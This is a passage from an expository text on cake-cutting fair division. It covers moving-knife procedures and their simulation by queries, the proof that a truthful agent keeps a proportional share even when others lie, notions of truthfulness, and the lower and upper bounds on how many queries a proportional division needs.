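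Agents with human reaction times also need a speed limit, because a very fast knife has the same effect as a jump. If no blade moves faster than s, an agent's value density is at most D and she reacts a time t late, then by her valuation the left piece has grown by at most Dst and the piece she would get has shrunk by at most 2Dst, so her envy is at most 3Dst. A referee can enforce the limit because everyone can see a jump, but nobody can see whether a knife is at its owner's true midpoint. If a knife jumps, the referee can put it back and ignore any call that came with the jump.

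However, an honest agent cannot always keep to the rule. For example, if she values the first quarter of the cake at 0.6, the middle half at nothing and the last quarter at 0.4, her midpoint jumps from 1/4 to 3/4 once the sword has passed cake worth 0.2 to her. The referee can solve this by holding the sword still while she moves her knife across. Brânzei and Nisan avoid the problem in their formal treatment by requiring continuity only for what they call hungry valuations, whose density is positive everywhere.

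### Why a moving knife is not a list of questions

The last-diminisher procedure can reproduce Dubins and Spanier's moving-knife procedure with cut queries, because the point where an agent calls out depends only on her own valuation and on where the slice begins. According to Brânzei and Nisan, Dubins and Spanier's is the only known moving-knife procedure that queries can reproduce exactly.

In Austin's procedure, the point where Ann calls depends on both agents' valuations. Bob's determines where the right knife is for each position of the left one, and Ann's determines whether the piece between the knives is worth half to her. Each query goes to only one agent. To test a position x of the left knife, the centre can ask Bob where the right knife would then be, and then ask Ann how much she values the piece between. After any finite number of tests, whole intervals of positions remain untested,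 and the point where Ann would call may be anywhere inside one of them.

As Ann watches real knives move, she compares the piece with a half at every position, and she may stop the knives at any of them. With a single call, she reports the result of infinitely many comparisons. A cut query also requires an agent to find one point among infinitely many, but she needs only her own valuation to find it.

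### A formal definition

For decades mathematicians could recognise a moving-knife procedure but had no definition of one. Brânzei and Nisan gave a definition that covers all the known examples, in which a procedure has finitely many steps and each step is a cut query, an evaluation query or a moving-knife step.

A moving-knife step has a fixed number of devices, each with a value that changes as time runs from a start to an end. The values must be Lipschitz continuous, which means they change at no more than some fixed rate. Each device is either a knife, whose value is a position on the cake, or a trigger, whose value can be any real number. The first device is a knife whose position equals the time. Each further device belongs to an agent, and the centre can work out its value at any given moment from the earlier devices and a fixed number of queries to that agent. The step ends at a moment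 when a trigger that changes sign between the start and the end is zero. The centre learns that moment and the values of all the devices then.

| Device | Austin | Stromquist |
|---|---|---|
| Knife that follows the time | The left knife | The sword |
| Other knives | The right knife, which the caller places | Each agent's knife, at her midpoint |
| Triggers | The other agent's value for the piece between the knives, minus 1/2 | For each agent, her value for the left piece minus her value for the better of the other two |

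Brânzei and Nisan add a fourth trigger to Stromquist's procedure. It combines the other three triggers and reaches zero only where the centre can hand out the pieces without envy.

They also require a procedure to be robust. If the centre replaces the exact outcome of every step with one that is off by up to ε, the final division must still be fair to within ε. This rules out procedures that are fair only when the centre runs them exactly. Their example is a variant of Austin's procedure that gives the first agent the whole cake unless both agents value the piece at exactly half. This extra rule never applies with real knives, but the slightest error triggers it.

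### Finding the crossing by halving

Since a trigger is negative at one end of the step and positive at the other, the centre can search for the zero by repeatedly halving the step and keeping the half in which the sign changes. With Ann and Bob this succeeds almost at once, because their crossing lies at 1/4. A new agent, Dan, who has density 2 on the left third of the cake and 1/2 on the rest, makes a better test of the method.

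Ann's midpoint is 1/2 and Dan's is 1/4. Brânzei and Nisan's version gives the knives to the agent whose midpoint is further right, so Ann holds them, and the piece between the knives is [x, x+1/2]. Dan values this piece at 3/4 when x = 0 and at 1/4 when x = 1/2, so he values it at exactly 1/2 for some x in between.

| Test | Piece between the knives | Dan's value | Distance from 1/2 | Crossing lies in |
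|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1/4,3/4] | 3/8 | 1/8 | [0,1/4] |
| 2 | [1/8,5/8] | 9/16 | 1/16 | [1/8,1/4] |
| 3 | [3/16,11/16] | 15/32 | 1/32 | [1/8,3/16] |
| 4 | [5/32,21/32] | 33/64 | 1/64 | [5/32,3/16] |
| 5 | [11/64,43/64] | 63/128 | 1/128 | [5/32,11/64] |

The crossing is at x = 1/6, where the piece is [1/6, 2/3]. Repeated halving never lands exactly on 1/6, but each test halves the error. A test takes three queries, two to Ann for the positions of the knives and one to Dan for his value. Eight tests (24 queries) bring the error below a thousandth, and 18 tests (54 queries) bring it below a millionth.

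Brânzei and Nisan's theorem extends this to every procedure that fits their definition. Suppose the numbers of agents, devices, steps and cuts are fixed, and all densities lie between two positive constants. Then, for any ε > 0, a query procedure can produce a division that is fair to within ε, with no more cuts than the original procedure allows, using on the order of log(1/ε) queries. For envy-freeness, "fair to within ε" means that no agent values another's share at more than ε above her own.

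In the strict version of the Robertson–Webb model, the centre may use only points that an agent has marked, so it cannot pick the middle moment itself. Instead, it asks the first agent to halve the remaining stretch of cake by value. After m halvings, the stretch is worth at most 2^(−m) to her. If her density is at least d, the stretch is at most 2^(−m)/d long. If no device changes faster than c per unit of time, every device is then within c·2^(−m)/d of its value at the crossing. This difference is at most ε once m reaches log₂(c/(dε)). In the permissive version, the centre can halve the time directly, so it does not need the lower limit on density.

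The centre needs neither limit for Austin's procedure. Dan might have nearly all his value in a small part of the good that hardly matters to Ann, and halving by her valuation would then take very long to divide his. So once the range in which the right-hand cut must lie is worth less than ε to Ann, the centre fixes the left-hand cut and starts halving the range by Dan's valuation instead. Wherever the right-hand cut falls in that range, Ann's value for the piece stays within ε of a half. Brânzei and Nisan also prove that no query procedure that makes only two cuts can do this with fewer than order log(1/ε) queries.

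A trigger may cross zero several times, in which case halving finds one of the crossings, not necessarily the first. Any crossing works in Austin's procedure, because the agents agree on a half at each one.

The questions must be asked in sequence, since each test depends on the result of the last. *Communication Complexity of Cake Cutting* (2017), a companion paper by Brânzei and Nisan, counts rounds of communication instead of queries. Their simulation of a moving knife takes on the order of log(1/ε) rounds, whereas their simulation of the Robertson–Webb model takes a constant number.

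## Why an honest agent is protected whatever the others do

The last-diminisher procedure and the moving-knife procedures of Austin and Stromquist each needed a separate proof that liars cannot harm an honest agent. A single proof covers all bounded query procedures. If such a procedure gives everyone a fair share when everyone answers truthfully, then, with one small addition to its rules, it gives every truthful agent a fair share even when all the others lie.

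### The promise

Gasarch, in *Definitions of Fairness and Properties of Protocols*, separates a procedure's instructions from its advice. Everyone can see whether an agent has followed an instruction, such as "cut the cake in two", but the others can't check whether she has followed the advice to make the two pieces equal in value, because only she knows her valuation. Honesty is advice, so a liar breaks no enforceable rule, and a procedure has to protect those who follow the advice even when others don't.

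The honest-agent guarantee is that if any agent answers all her questions truthfully, the procedure stops and gives her a share worth at least 1/n by her own valuation V, whatever V is and however the others reply.

The guarantee requires a single way of answering that depends only on V and works whatever the others do. It would be much weaker if the agent's way of answering could depend on what the others do. Suppose Ann and Bob each secretly write "heads" or "tails", and Ann gets the whole cake if they match and Bob gets it if they don't. Whatever Bob writes, Ann could have won the cake by writing the same word, but she has to choose without seeing his, so either word could leave her with nothing.

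Edmonds and Pruhs (2011), in *Cake Cutting Really Is Not a Piece of Cake*, promise a fair share to every honest agent, even if the others are greedy, deceitful or colluding. They add that liars who end up with less than a fair share cannot blame the procedure. Aziz and Mackenzie, in *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol*, define a procedure as envy-free if it guarantees that an agent who reports her real valuation will envy nobody.

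### The proof

*Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (2012) treats the agents in a query procedure as oracles, meaning sources of answers whose inner workings don't matter. The centre never sees a valuation. Its next question depends only on the replies so far, and the final division depends only on the full list of replies.

Suppose Ann is honest, while Bob and Carol answer as they please. Suppose also that Bob's replies fit some valuation V′, meaning that all of them would be true under V′, and that Carol's replies fit some valuation V″. These need not be their real valuations. We can compare the actual run with an imaginary one in which Ann shares the cake with two honest agents whose valuations are V′ and V″.

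1. The first question is the same in both runs, because the centre has heard nothing yet.
2. The reply is also the same. If the question goes to Ann, she answers truthfully from the same valuation in both runs. If it goes to Bob or Carol, the actual reply is the true one under V′ or V″.
3. The centre has now heard the same replies in both runs, so it asks the same next question, and so on until the procedure stops.
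4. Both runs therefore end in the same division. Everyone in the imaginary run is honest, so Ann's share there is worth at least a third to her. She has the same share and the same valuation in the actual run.

For example, suppose Ann cuts at 1/2 and Bob, who values the left half at 3/4, says it is worth 1/4 to him. Carol, who values the left half at 1/4, would honestly give the same answer. The centre cannot distinguish this run from one with Ann and Carol, and Ann gets her half in both.

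Some cut queries have more than one true answer. If the rules require the leftmost one, as in *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption* (2026), V′ must make Bob's mark the leftmost. If the rules accept any true answer, the procedure must be fair whichever true answers the agents give, and this includes the actual run.

The proof also assumes that the run ends, which is certain only if the procedure is bounded. Suppose the centre asks Bob to value [0,1/2], [0,1/4], [0,1/8] and so on until he reports less than 1. Every honest agent eventually does, because the value of these intervals shrinks to 0. But if Bob answers 1 every time, the run never ends and Ann never gets her share. Any finite number of these replies fits a valuation with all its value close to 0, but no single valuation fits the infinite list. A bounded procedure must end as long as the replies up to each point fit some valuations,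 because honest agents with those valuations would give the same replies, and the limit holds for them.

### Replies that fit no valuation

Bob may also give replies that no honest agent could give. Suppose Ann cuts at 1/2, the centre asks Bob to value both halves, and he answers 0.4 each time. A procedure that is fair when everyone is honest may have no rule for this case, or an absurd one. It could give Bob the whole cake whenever his values for the two halves add up to less than 1. Ann would then get nothing, but the procedure would still be fair when everyone is honest, because the rule would never apply.

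Arndt and colleagues describe the standard remedy. When no valuation fits both an agent's new reply and the earlier ones, the centre chooses any valuation that fits the earlier replies and uses it to answer this question and all later ones on the agent's behalf. Bob's first reply puts the left half at 0.4, so the centre records 0.6 for the right half and gives him that half, though he really values it at 1/4. His recorded replies now fit a valuation, so the proof applies again. The remedy never affects an honest agent, because her replies always fit her own valuation.

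The centre can detect an impossible reply by checking whether any valuation fits all the replies so far. Let F(x) be the agent's value for [0,x]. Then F(0) = 0, F(1) = 1, and F never decreases. If she values [x,y] at r, or marks y when asked for a slice worth r starting at x, then F(y) − F(x) = r. If cut queries must return the smallest suitable point, F must also be strictly lower at every point mentioned so far between x and the mark than at the mark. After each reply, the centre checks whether it can give F a value at every point mentioned so far that meets these conditions. If it can, joining neighbouring points with straight lines gives a valuation that fits the replies and whose density is a step function. Otherwise, no valuation fits.

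Suppose Bob gives 1/2 as his halfway point, then values [0,1/4] at 0.3, and then marks 1/8 as the end of a slice from 0 worth 0.35. The third reply is impossible, because F would have to fall from 0.35 at 1/8 to 0.3 at 1/4. On the straight line from 0.3 at 1/4 to 0.5 at 1/2, F reaches 0.35 at 5/16, so the centre records 5/16 as Bob's mark instead. This correction takes no extra queries.

The check catches only replies that fit no valuation. Bob's first reply was also false, since his real halfway point is 1/3, but it fits a valuation, so the centre can't tell that he lied. Ann's protection doesn't depend on the centre knowing this.

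### Timing, collusion and chance

The argument uses V′ and V″ only after the run is over, when all the replies are on record, so it does not matter how Bob and Carol chose their replies. They may know Ann's valuation exactly, wait to hear her marks before answering, or follow a joint plan and share the proceeds. If several agents are honest, each of them is protected by the same argument.

Some procedures toss coins, for instance to decide whom to question next. If such a procedure guarantees a fair division however the coins land, the proof applies to each possible sequence of tosses separately. So even if Bob learns all the results in advance, he cannot push Ann below her fair share.

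A procedure that is fair only on average gives an honest agent less protection. Suppose the centre tosses a coin in public and then asks Bob for his halfway point. On heads, Ann gets the whole cake if his mark is to the left of 1/2, and Bob gets it otherwise. On tails, the rule is reversed. If Bob is honest, Ann has an even chance of the whole cake whatever his valuation is, so she gets half on average. But Bob sees the coin before he replies, so he can always put his mark on the side that leaves her with nothing. Each of his two replies fits some valuation, but no single valuation fits both, so no honest agent would produce the same average.

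### Envy-freeness

The two runs in the proof end with the same division, so Bob's and Carol's shares are the same in both. Ann compares all three shares by her own valuation, so if she envies nobody in the imaginary run, she envies nobody in the actual one. An agent who lies has no such protection and may well end up envious.

The argument also applies to any property that depends only on the division and the honest agent's own valuation, such as getting at least half of a fair share or envying nobody by more than ε. But the procedure must work for every valuation that a liar might imitate. The envy-free procedure in Aziz (2026), *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, meets this condition because its proof covers all valuations that are never negative and give no value to single points.

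### Why no other strategy guarantees more

An honest agent is guaranteed a share worth at least 1/n of the total by her own valuation, and no other way of answering can guarantee her more. If all the other agents share Ann's valuation and answer truthfully, each is guaranteed at least 1/n by that valuation, whatever Ann replies. Together they hold at least (n−1)/n of the value, which leaves at most 1/n for her.

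Since Ann cannot rule this case out, 1/n is the most any strategy can guarantee her. Game theorists call a strategy that achieves the highest possible guarantee a maximin strategy. Bu, Song and Tao (2021), in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, give this proof for procedures in which agents submit their whole valuations. The proof also works for queries, because the others' guarantees hold however Ann adapts her replies.

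Honesty may not be the only maximin strategy. Bu and colleagues show that in Dubins and Spanier's procedure, an agent with Ann's uniform valuation has a lie that never leaves her worse off than honesty and sometimes leaves her better off. She answers as if she valued the first part of the cake unevenly, and she picks the false valuation so that any interval worth 1/n under it is worth at least 1/n under her real one, which preserves her guarantee. So an agent who cares about her worst case has good reason to avoid risky lies, but the maximin argument alone does not rule out safe ones.

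*Better Ways to Cut a Cake* (Brams, Jones and Klamler, 2007) assumes that an agent never tries for a better piece if doing so might leave her with less than her maximin share. Walsh's *Online cake cutting* makes the same assumption, and *Non-Exploitable Protocols for Repeated Cake Cutting* (Tamuz, Vardi and Ziani, 2018) calls it standard. This assumption explains why the cutter in cut-and-choose makes two pieces she values equally, since any other cut risks leaving her with the one she values less.

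Brams and colleagues' model makes a claim about agents' motives, but the guarantee given by Edmonds and Pruhs, and by Aziz and Mackenzie, holds whatever those motives are. If Bob likes to gamble, or would give up cake to spite Ann, the model predicts his behaviour wrongly, but Ann is as safe as before. Tamuz and colleagues do not use the Robertson–Webb model in their own work because it assumes truthful replies. The usual definition does assume this, but a procedure designed on that assumption still protects an honest agent when the others lie.

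### Weak and strong truthfulness

Brams and colleagues call a procedure strategy-proof if no agent can be certain of doing better by lying. Walsh calls the same property weak truthfulness, following earlier work by Yiling Chen and colleagues. Most authors now use "truthful" or "strategy-proof" to mean strong truthfulness, which requires that honesty always be at least as good as any lie, even for an agent who knows everything about the others. *Equivalence of Models of Cake-Cutting Protocols* (2021) follows this usage.

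The table compares these properties with the honest-agent guarantee, using cut-and-choose and a rule that always gives Ann the whole cake.

| Property | Requirement | Cut-and-choose | Ann gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-agent guarantee | Honesty brings at least 1/n, whatever the others do | Yes | No |
| Weak truthfulness | For every lie, there is some case in which honesty does at least as well | Yes | Yes |
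| Strong truthfulness | For every lie, honesty does at least as well in every case | No | Yes |

The rule that gives Ann everything is strongly truthful because no reply changes the allocation, but it leaves Bob with nothing. Cut-and-choose protects both agents, but a cutter who knows the chooser's tastes can gain by reporting a false midpoint.

Weak truthfulness follows from the guarantee. When the others share Ann's valuation and answer honestly, she can't get more than 1/n by lying, and she gets at least that by answering honestly. Every proportional query procedure that protects honest agents is therefore weakly truthful, so calling it weakly truthful adds nothing to calling it proportional.

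Brams and colleagues consider a two-agent procedure that gives both agents the same value from their own shares, and they classify it as open to manipulation. An agent can claim that nearly all her value lies at the two ends of the cake while keeping her true halfway point, and this moves the cut in her favour if the other agent's halfway point is different. If the two points coincide, she gets exactly half whether or not she lies. Because the gain is not certain, the procedure is strategy-proof by their own definition, as the theorem of Bu and colleagues implies. Weak truthfulness therefore allows a lie that can help an agent and never leaves her worse off.

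Simina Brânzei and Peter Bro Miltersen proved that every strongly truthful query procedure leaves at least one agent with an empty piece, so no such procedure can give the honest-agent guarantee.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof carries over only properties that Ann can judge by her own valuation, so it does not cover equal satisfaction. Suppose the centre collects whole valuations from Ann and Bob and cuts where both value their own shares equally. If both report honestly, it cuts at 2/5 and gives Bob the left part and Ann the right, each worth 3/5 to its owner. If Bob claims to have Ann's uniform valuation, the cut moves to 1/2. Each agent then has a half by the reported valuations, but Bob's share is really worth 3/4 to him. Ann still gets the half she is guaranteed, but she loses the extra 1/10 she would have had if Bob were honest, and the two are no longer equally satisfied.

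Efficiency can fail in the same way. A division is efficient if no other division is better for one agent and at least as good for the others. Suppose Bob claims to have Carol's valuation, and the centre gives him [2/3,1] and Carol [0,2/3]. By the reported valuations, each agent gets exactly half and the division is efficient. But Bob really values his piece at 1/6 and Carol's at 5/6, while Carol values the two equally, so swapping them would make him better off and her no worse off.

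An honest agent isn't guaranteed more than 1/n, even when the agents' tastes differ. Arndt and colleagues note that, when everyone answers honestly, some procedures give every agent strictly more than 1/n whenever two agents disagree about the value of some part of the cake. But if Bob and Carol both answer as Ann would, the centre gets the same replies as it would from three agents with Ann's tastes. It then gives Bob and Carol at least a third each by Ann's valuation, so Ann gets at most a third, however much their real tastes differ from hers.

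An honest agent can also lose some of her surplus when others learn from her past answers. Tamuz and colleagues study a chooser who plays cut-and-choose every day with a new cutter and a new cake. Suppose Bob is the chooser, and on the first day he takes the left half of a cake cut at 1/2. On the second day Carol cuts. Her honest cut is at 2/3, which would give Bob a piece worth 5/6 to him and leave her with exactly half. If she knows what he chose the day before, she can cut at 1/2 instead, confident that he will take the left half again. Each then gets 3/4 by their own valuation. Bob still gets more than his guaranteed half, but less than the 5/6 he would have had from Carol's honest cut.

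Tamuz and colleagues prevent this by having the rules fix some of the cuts, and three cuts a day are enough. The chooser's earlier choices then never reveal which piece he will prefer, because whichever piece he chooses, some valuation fits both that choice and his earlier ones.

The guarantee also needs a procedure that is fair when everyone is honest, and sometimes no such procedure exists. Walsh considers agents who arrive one after another, some leaving with their shares before the last arrives. The last agent may value only cake that others have already taken, so no procedure in this setting can be proportional, even if nobody lies. Walsh therefore uses a weaker form of proportionality, in which each agent gets a fair part of the cake left when she arrives.

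### Errors in an honest agent's replies

Edmonds and Pruhs give the example of heirs dividing an estate, and doubt that anyone could value an arbitrary collection of items to within a penny. They introduce approximate queries, in which the true value of the slice an agent marks may be above or below the value requested by a factor of up to 1+ε.

In the last-diminisher procedure, suppose the centre asks in every round for a slice worth 1/n of the original cake. An honest agent who wins a slice gets at least 1/((1+ε)n), so she loses very little. An honest agent who never wins one can lose far more. Each slice that another agent takes may be worth as much as (1+ε)/n to her, because she may have put her mark too far to the right. After n−1 such slices, the remaining cake is worth at least 1 − (n−1)(1+ε)/n = (1 − (n−1)ε)/n to her. With ε = 1% and 100 agents, this bound is a hundredth of a fair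 share, and with 101 agents it is zero.

The loss is much smaller if the centre asks each of the k remaining agents for 1/k of what is left. If an agent can evaluate the remaining cake exactly and errs only in her marks, each slice that goes to someone else is worth at most (1+ε)/k of that cake to her. She ends up with at least (1−ε)(1−ε/2)(1−ε/3)⋯(1−ε/(n−1)) of a fair share. The table gives the worst case for an honest agent whose marks are off by up to 1%.

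| Number of agents | Asked for 1/n of the original cake | Asked for 1/k of what is left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.0% of a fair share | 98.5% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 97.2% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 94.9% |

Under the first rule, the last agent bears the whole loss from every error. Under the second, the remaining agents all ask for slightly less after each error, which spreads the loss over the later shares. Both rules give the same guarantee to an agent who answers exactly, so it alone doesn't show which procedure is better for people who make mistakes.

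Errors can also make honest replies look impossible. If Ann reports that the two halves of the cake are worth 0.50 and 0.51 to her, no valuation fits both replies, and under the standard remedy the centre would stop questioning her. A centre that expects small errors can instead correct only the reply that doesn't fit and keep questioning her. This gives Bob and Carol no extra power over the honest agents, since the recorded replies still fit a valuation.

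### Procedures for restricted valuations

Some procedures are correct only for certain kinds of valuation. The proof then requires that the honest agent's valuation be of a permitted kind and that the liars' replies be consistent with valuations of that kind.

An honest agent is still protected if a bounded procedure is only known to be fair when every agent's density is a step function with finitely many steps. Whatever Ann's real density is, some such step function gives the same values as hers on every interval between the points the centre asked about and the ends of the shares. She would have given the same replies with that density, and the shares are worth the same to her under both. The liars' replies also fit step functions, so the procedure's guarantee applies and the division is fair to Ann.

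Arndt and colleagues first prove their procedure correct for agents who give every part of the cake a positive value. Bob can violate this restriction with a single reply, by saying that some interval is worth 0 to him. The centre could treat this reply as impossible and record a small positive value instead. That protects Ann, but if Bob is honest, the centre is now working with a valuation that isn't his.

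Arndt and colleagues therefore adapt the procedure so that the centre stores each agent's mark the first time it needs it and uses the stored value in every later comparison. Otherwise, an agent whose mark falls in a worthless stretch may name a different point in it each time the centre asks. Because the procedure compares the order of the agents' marks many times, a shifting mark could change the order halfway through.

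## How many questions a proportional division needs

When Steinhaus described the last-diminisher procedure in 1948, he remarked that finding the smallest number of cuts needed for a fair division was an interesting problem. His procedure takes about n²/2 questions for n agents, while Even and Paz's 1984 procedure takes on the order of n log n. Later proofs showed that no deterministic procedure, meaning one that makes no random choices, can improve on that order when all questions are counted. If only cut queries are counted, on the order of n are enough, as Arndt and colleagues showed in 2026, refuting a conjecture by Even and Paz.

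### Halving the group

Even and Paz's procedure splits both the cake and the agents in every round. A group of k agents who share a stretch of cake goes through three steps:

1. Let m be half of k, rounded down. Each agent marks the point that leaves a fraction m/k of the stretch's value to its left, by her own valuation.
2. The centre cuts at the mth mark from the left.
3. The owners of the first m marks share the part to the left of the cut, and the other k−m agents share the part to the right. Each group then starts again at step 1, until every agent is alone with a piece.

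Suppose Dan joins Ann, Bob and Carol, with a new valuation that has density 3/2 on [1/4,3/4] and 1/2 elsewhere. Bob's halfway point is 1/3, Ann's and Dan's are both 1/2, and Carol's is 2/3. The second mark from the left is at 1/2, so the centre cuts there. It can break the tie between Ann and Dan either way, and it sends Bob and Ann to the left and Dan and Carol to the right.

Bob values [0,1/2] at 3/4 and Ann values it at 1/2, but both mark 1/4 as the point that halves its value. The centre gives Bob [0,1/4] and Ann [1/4,1/2]. Dan values [1/2,1] at 1/2 and marks 2/3 as his halving point, while Carol values it at 3/4 and marks 3/4. Dan's mark is further left, so he gets [1/2,2/3] and Carol gets [2/3,1].

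| Agent | Bob's share [0,1/4] | Ann's share [1/4,1/2] | Dan's share [1/2,2/3] | Carol's share [2/3,1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Ann | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Dan | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Carol | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The division is proportional because each split preserves the abundance condition, under which each of the k agents in a group values the group's stretch at k/n or more. Suppose m of the k agents go left. An honest agent who goes left has her mark at or before the cut, so the left part is worth at least m/k of the stretch to her, and therefore at least m/n. An honest agent who goes right has her mark at or after the cut, so she values the right part at (k−m)/n or more. When an honest agent is alone in her group, she values her piece at 1/n or more, which is at least a quarter when there are four agents.

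Each agent answers one cut query per round, and the number of rounds is log₂ n, rounded up. Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, uses this argument in his lecture slides to prove the n log n bound. The table gives the exact number of cut queries.

| Agents | Last-diminisher procedure | Even and Paz's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 54 | 34 |
| 100 | 5,049 | 672 |
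| 1,000 | 500,499 | 9,976 |

The centre can halve a stretch by value without first using an evaluation query to find out what the stretch is worth to each agent, by asking for marks as fractions of the whole cake, measured from 0. In the second round, Bob and Ann would mark the points where the value from the left end reaches a quarter, which are 1/6 for Bob and 1/4 for Ann. Bob would get [0,1/6], worth 1/4 to him, and Ann [1/6,1/2], worth 1/3 to her.

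Envy is still possible: in the first version, Ann envies Carol and Dan envies Ann. But Brams, Jones and Klamler (2010) found in *Divide-and-Conquer* that, among a class of proportional procedures that make only n−1 physical cuts, this one minimises the largest number of agents any one agent can envy. An agent sent left values the whole right part at no more than half, so she must think at least one agent there has no more than an average share. With four agents, she can therefore envy at most one other, while the first agent to leave in the last-diminisher procedure can envy two.

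### Why n log n questions are necessary

When each of n agents receives a connected piece, the pieces can lie in n! orders from left to right, and for some sets of valuations only one order allows a proportional division. Woeginger and Sgall constructed one family of instances for each order and counted how many questions it takes to tell the families apart.

Each agent has all her value in n+1 tiny spots, worth 1/(n+1) each. The first spot is at the left end of the cake for everyone. The others form n clusters, and cluster i contains every agent's i/n mark, the point where the value from the left end reaches i/n. The marks within a cluster lie side by side. In cluster i, the agents who come before the ith agent in the hidden order have their marks to the left of hers, and those who come after her have theirs to the right.

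A single spot is worth less than 1/n, so a connected piece has to reach from one cluster to the next. The agent who gets the ith piece needs the cut at its right end to fall at or after her i/n mark, and the agent who gets the next piece needs the same cut to fall at or before her own i/n mark. If the centre hands out the pieces in any order but the hidden one, then for some i, the agent with piece i is at place i or later in the hidden order, and the agent with piece i+1 is at place i or earlier. The second agent's i/n mark is then to the left of the first agent's, so no cut satisfies both.

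So the centre must find out the hidden order. Woeginger and Sgall imagine an adversary who answers for all the agents and reveals as little as possible. When the centre asks an agent for her i/n mark, the adversary follows three rules:

- If she comes before place i in the hidden order, he gives the leftmost free position in cluster i.
- If she comes after place i, he gives the rightmost free position.
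- If she is at place i, he gives the ith position.

The centre already knows these possible positions, so it learns only which of the three cases applies. Replies to cut queries for other values fall in the same tiny spots and reveal no more. An evaluation query has at most two possible replies, because it reveals only whether one agent's mark lies to the left or right of another's.

After q questions, the centre can have seen at most 3^q different sequences of replies. It needs a different sequence for each of the n! orders, so q must be at least log₃(n!), which grows in proportion to n log n. For 100 agents, this minimum is 332 questions, about half of the 672 that Even and Paz's procedure uses. For 1,000 agents, the minimum is 5,382 and the procedure uses 9,976.

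### Disconnected pieces

The proof does not cover procedures that may give an agent several intervals. Woeginger and Sgall point out that the centre could solve all these instances with a number of cuts proportional to n, by giving each agent two of her own tiny spots, worth 2/(n+1) together. They could not extend the proof even to a circular cake, where one agent's piece may run past the point where 0 and 1 meet.

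Edmonds and Pruhs closed this gap by considering the length of each agent's piece. They call a piece thin if its total length is at most 2/n of the cake. Fewer than half of the n pieces can be longer than this, since n/2 such pieces would be longer than the whole cake. So in a proportional division, more than half of the agents get a thin piece worth at least 1/n to them. They prove that finding such a piece for a single agent takes on the order of log n questions.

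The adversary now builds each agent's valuation by cutting the cake into thirds, cutting each third into thirds, and so on until the intervals have length 2/n. At every step, one heavy third gets half of the interval's value and two light thirds get a quarter each. The density is therefore multiplied by 3/2 in the heavy third and by 3/4 in each light third. An interval of length 2/n is worth at least 1/n only if its density is at least 1/2, so roughly two in five of the steps to it must be heavy. With 118,098 agents there are ten steps, and at least four must be heavy.

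The adversary decides which thirds are heavy only when he needs to answer a question. Each question involves at most two points of the cake, the ends of an interval. For each point, he settles which thirds are heavy in all the nested intervals that contain it, always putting the point in a light third. The path to a small interval elsewhere shares some of these light steps and then branches off, so each point reveals at most one more heavy step towards that interval, at the branch. Each question therefore reveals at most two heavy steps on the way to any one interval. If the centre gives an agent a thin interval after too few questions, the adversary makes all the undecided steps light, and her interval is worth less than 1/n.

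If a thin piece consists of several intervals, at least one of them is as dense as the whole piece, and the argument applies to that interval. Since more than n/2 agents must be satisfied, the total number of questions is of order n log n.

This bound has a much smaller constant than Woeginger and Sgall's, but it also holds for much weaker guarantees. The centre still needs on the order of n log n questions if it guarantees each agent only 1/n^1.5 of the cake, which for 100 agents is a thousandth instead of a hundredth. The same is true for any exponent below 2.

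### What chance changes

The adversary can steer the centre away from heavy thirds only because he knows which question comes next. If the centre chooses its questions at random, it can often find a thin and valuable piece for one agent with two cut queries. It picks j uniformly at random from 1 to n and asks the agent for her (j−1)/n and j/n marks. The slice between them is worth exactly 1/n to her. Her n slices have a total length of 1, so fewer than half of them are longer than 2/n, and the chosen slice is at most 2/n long with probability greater than 1/2.

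Slices chosen for different agents can overlap. Edmonds and Pruhs found a randomised procedure that handles this with on the order of n questions, provided that each agent will accept a constant fraction of a fair share. *How to solve the cake-cutting problem in sublinear time* (Ito and Ueda, 2018) gives its success rate when the target is 1/(cn) of the cake for each agent, where c must be above 32. It succeeds at least 90% of the time with c = 64, and at least 98% with c = 128. The centre can check the result with evaluation queries and try again if it fails. However, c = 64 guarantees each agent only 1/64 of a fair share, which is 1/6,400 of the cake when there are 100 agents.

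Ito and Ueda use the procedure to serve a few agents early. Suppose 10 out of 640 agents need their shares before the centre can question the rest. The centre can run the procedure for these ten alone with c = 64, which guarantees each of them 1/640 of the cake, a full fair share. The number of questions is then proportional to 10, not 640, but the cake the other agents wanted may be gone. Ito and Ueda's more elaborate procedures limit how many of these other agents can lose out.

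For exact shares, Even and Paz gave a randomised version of their own procedure. It finds the middle mark without asking for all of them:

1. The centre picks an agent at random and asks for her halfway mark.
2. It asks each of the others to value the cake up to that mark. An agent who values it at more than half has her own mark further left.
3. If the mark isn't the one the centre needs, it repeats the process with the agents whose marks lie on the correct side.

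In the example with four agents, suppose the centre picks Carol, who marks 2/3. Bob values [0,2/3] at 5/6, Dan at 3/4 and Ann at 2/3, so their marks are all further left. The centre then picks Ann, who marks 1/2, and finds that only Bob's mark is further left. Ann's mark is therefore the second from the left, and the centre has found it with two cut queries and five evaluations instead of four cut queries.

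Finding the middle of n marks takes on the order of log n cut queries on average. Across the rounds, there are n/2^i groups of size 2^i, and each needs about i cut queries, so the total number of cut queries is proportional to n(1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + ...) = 2n. The procedure still needs on the order of n log n evaluations, because each agent evaluates at least one piece per round on average.

A randomized procedure can therefore use fewer cuts, but not fewer questions in total if the pieces must be connected. Edmonds and Pruhs stated this without proof in 2011, and Arndt, Pruhs and Tran proved it in 2026. They choose Woeginger and Sgall's hidden order uniformly at random and place each mark at random among the positions that the order allows. After any sequence of replies, the orders still possible are equally likely. Each question splits these orders into three groups and gives the most information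 on average when the groups are the same size. The centre therefore needs at least log₃(n!) questions on average to find the order, the same as in the deterministic bound.

This bound applies to the average number of questions a deterministic procedure asks over random orders. A randomised procedure is a random choice among deterministic ones, so the bound holds for it too, and there must be some order on which it asks at least that many questions on average.

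| What each agent must get | Without chance | With chance |
|---|---|---|
| A connected piece worth 1/n | Order n log n | Order n log n |
| Any piece worth 1/n | Order n log n | Between order n and order n log n |
| Any piece worth a fixed small fraction of 1/n | Order n log n | Order n |

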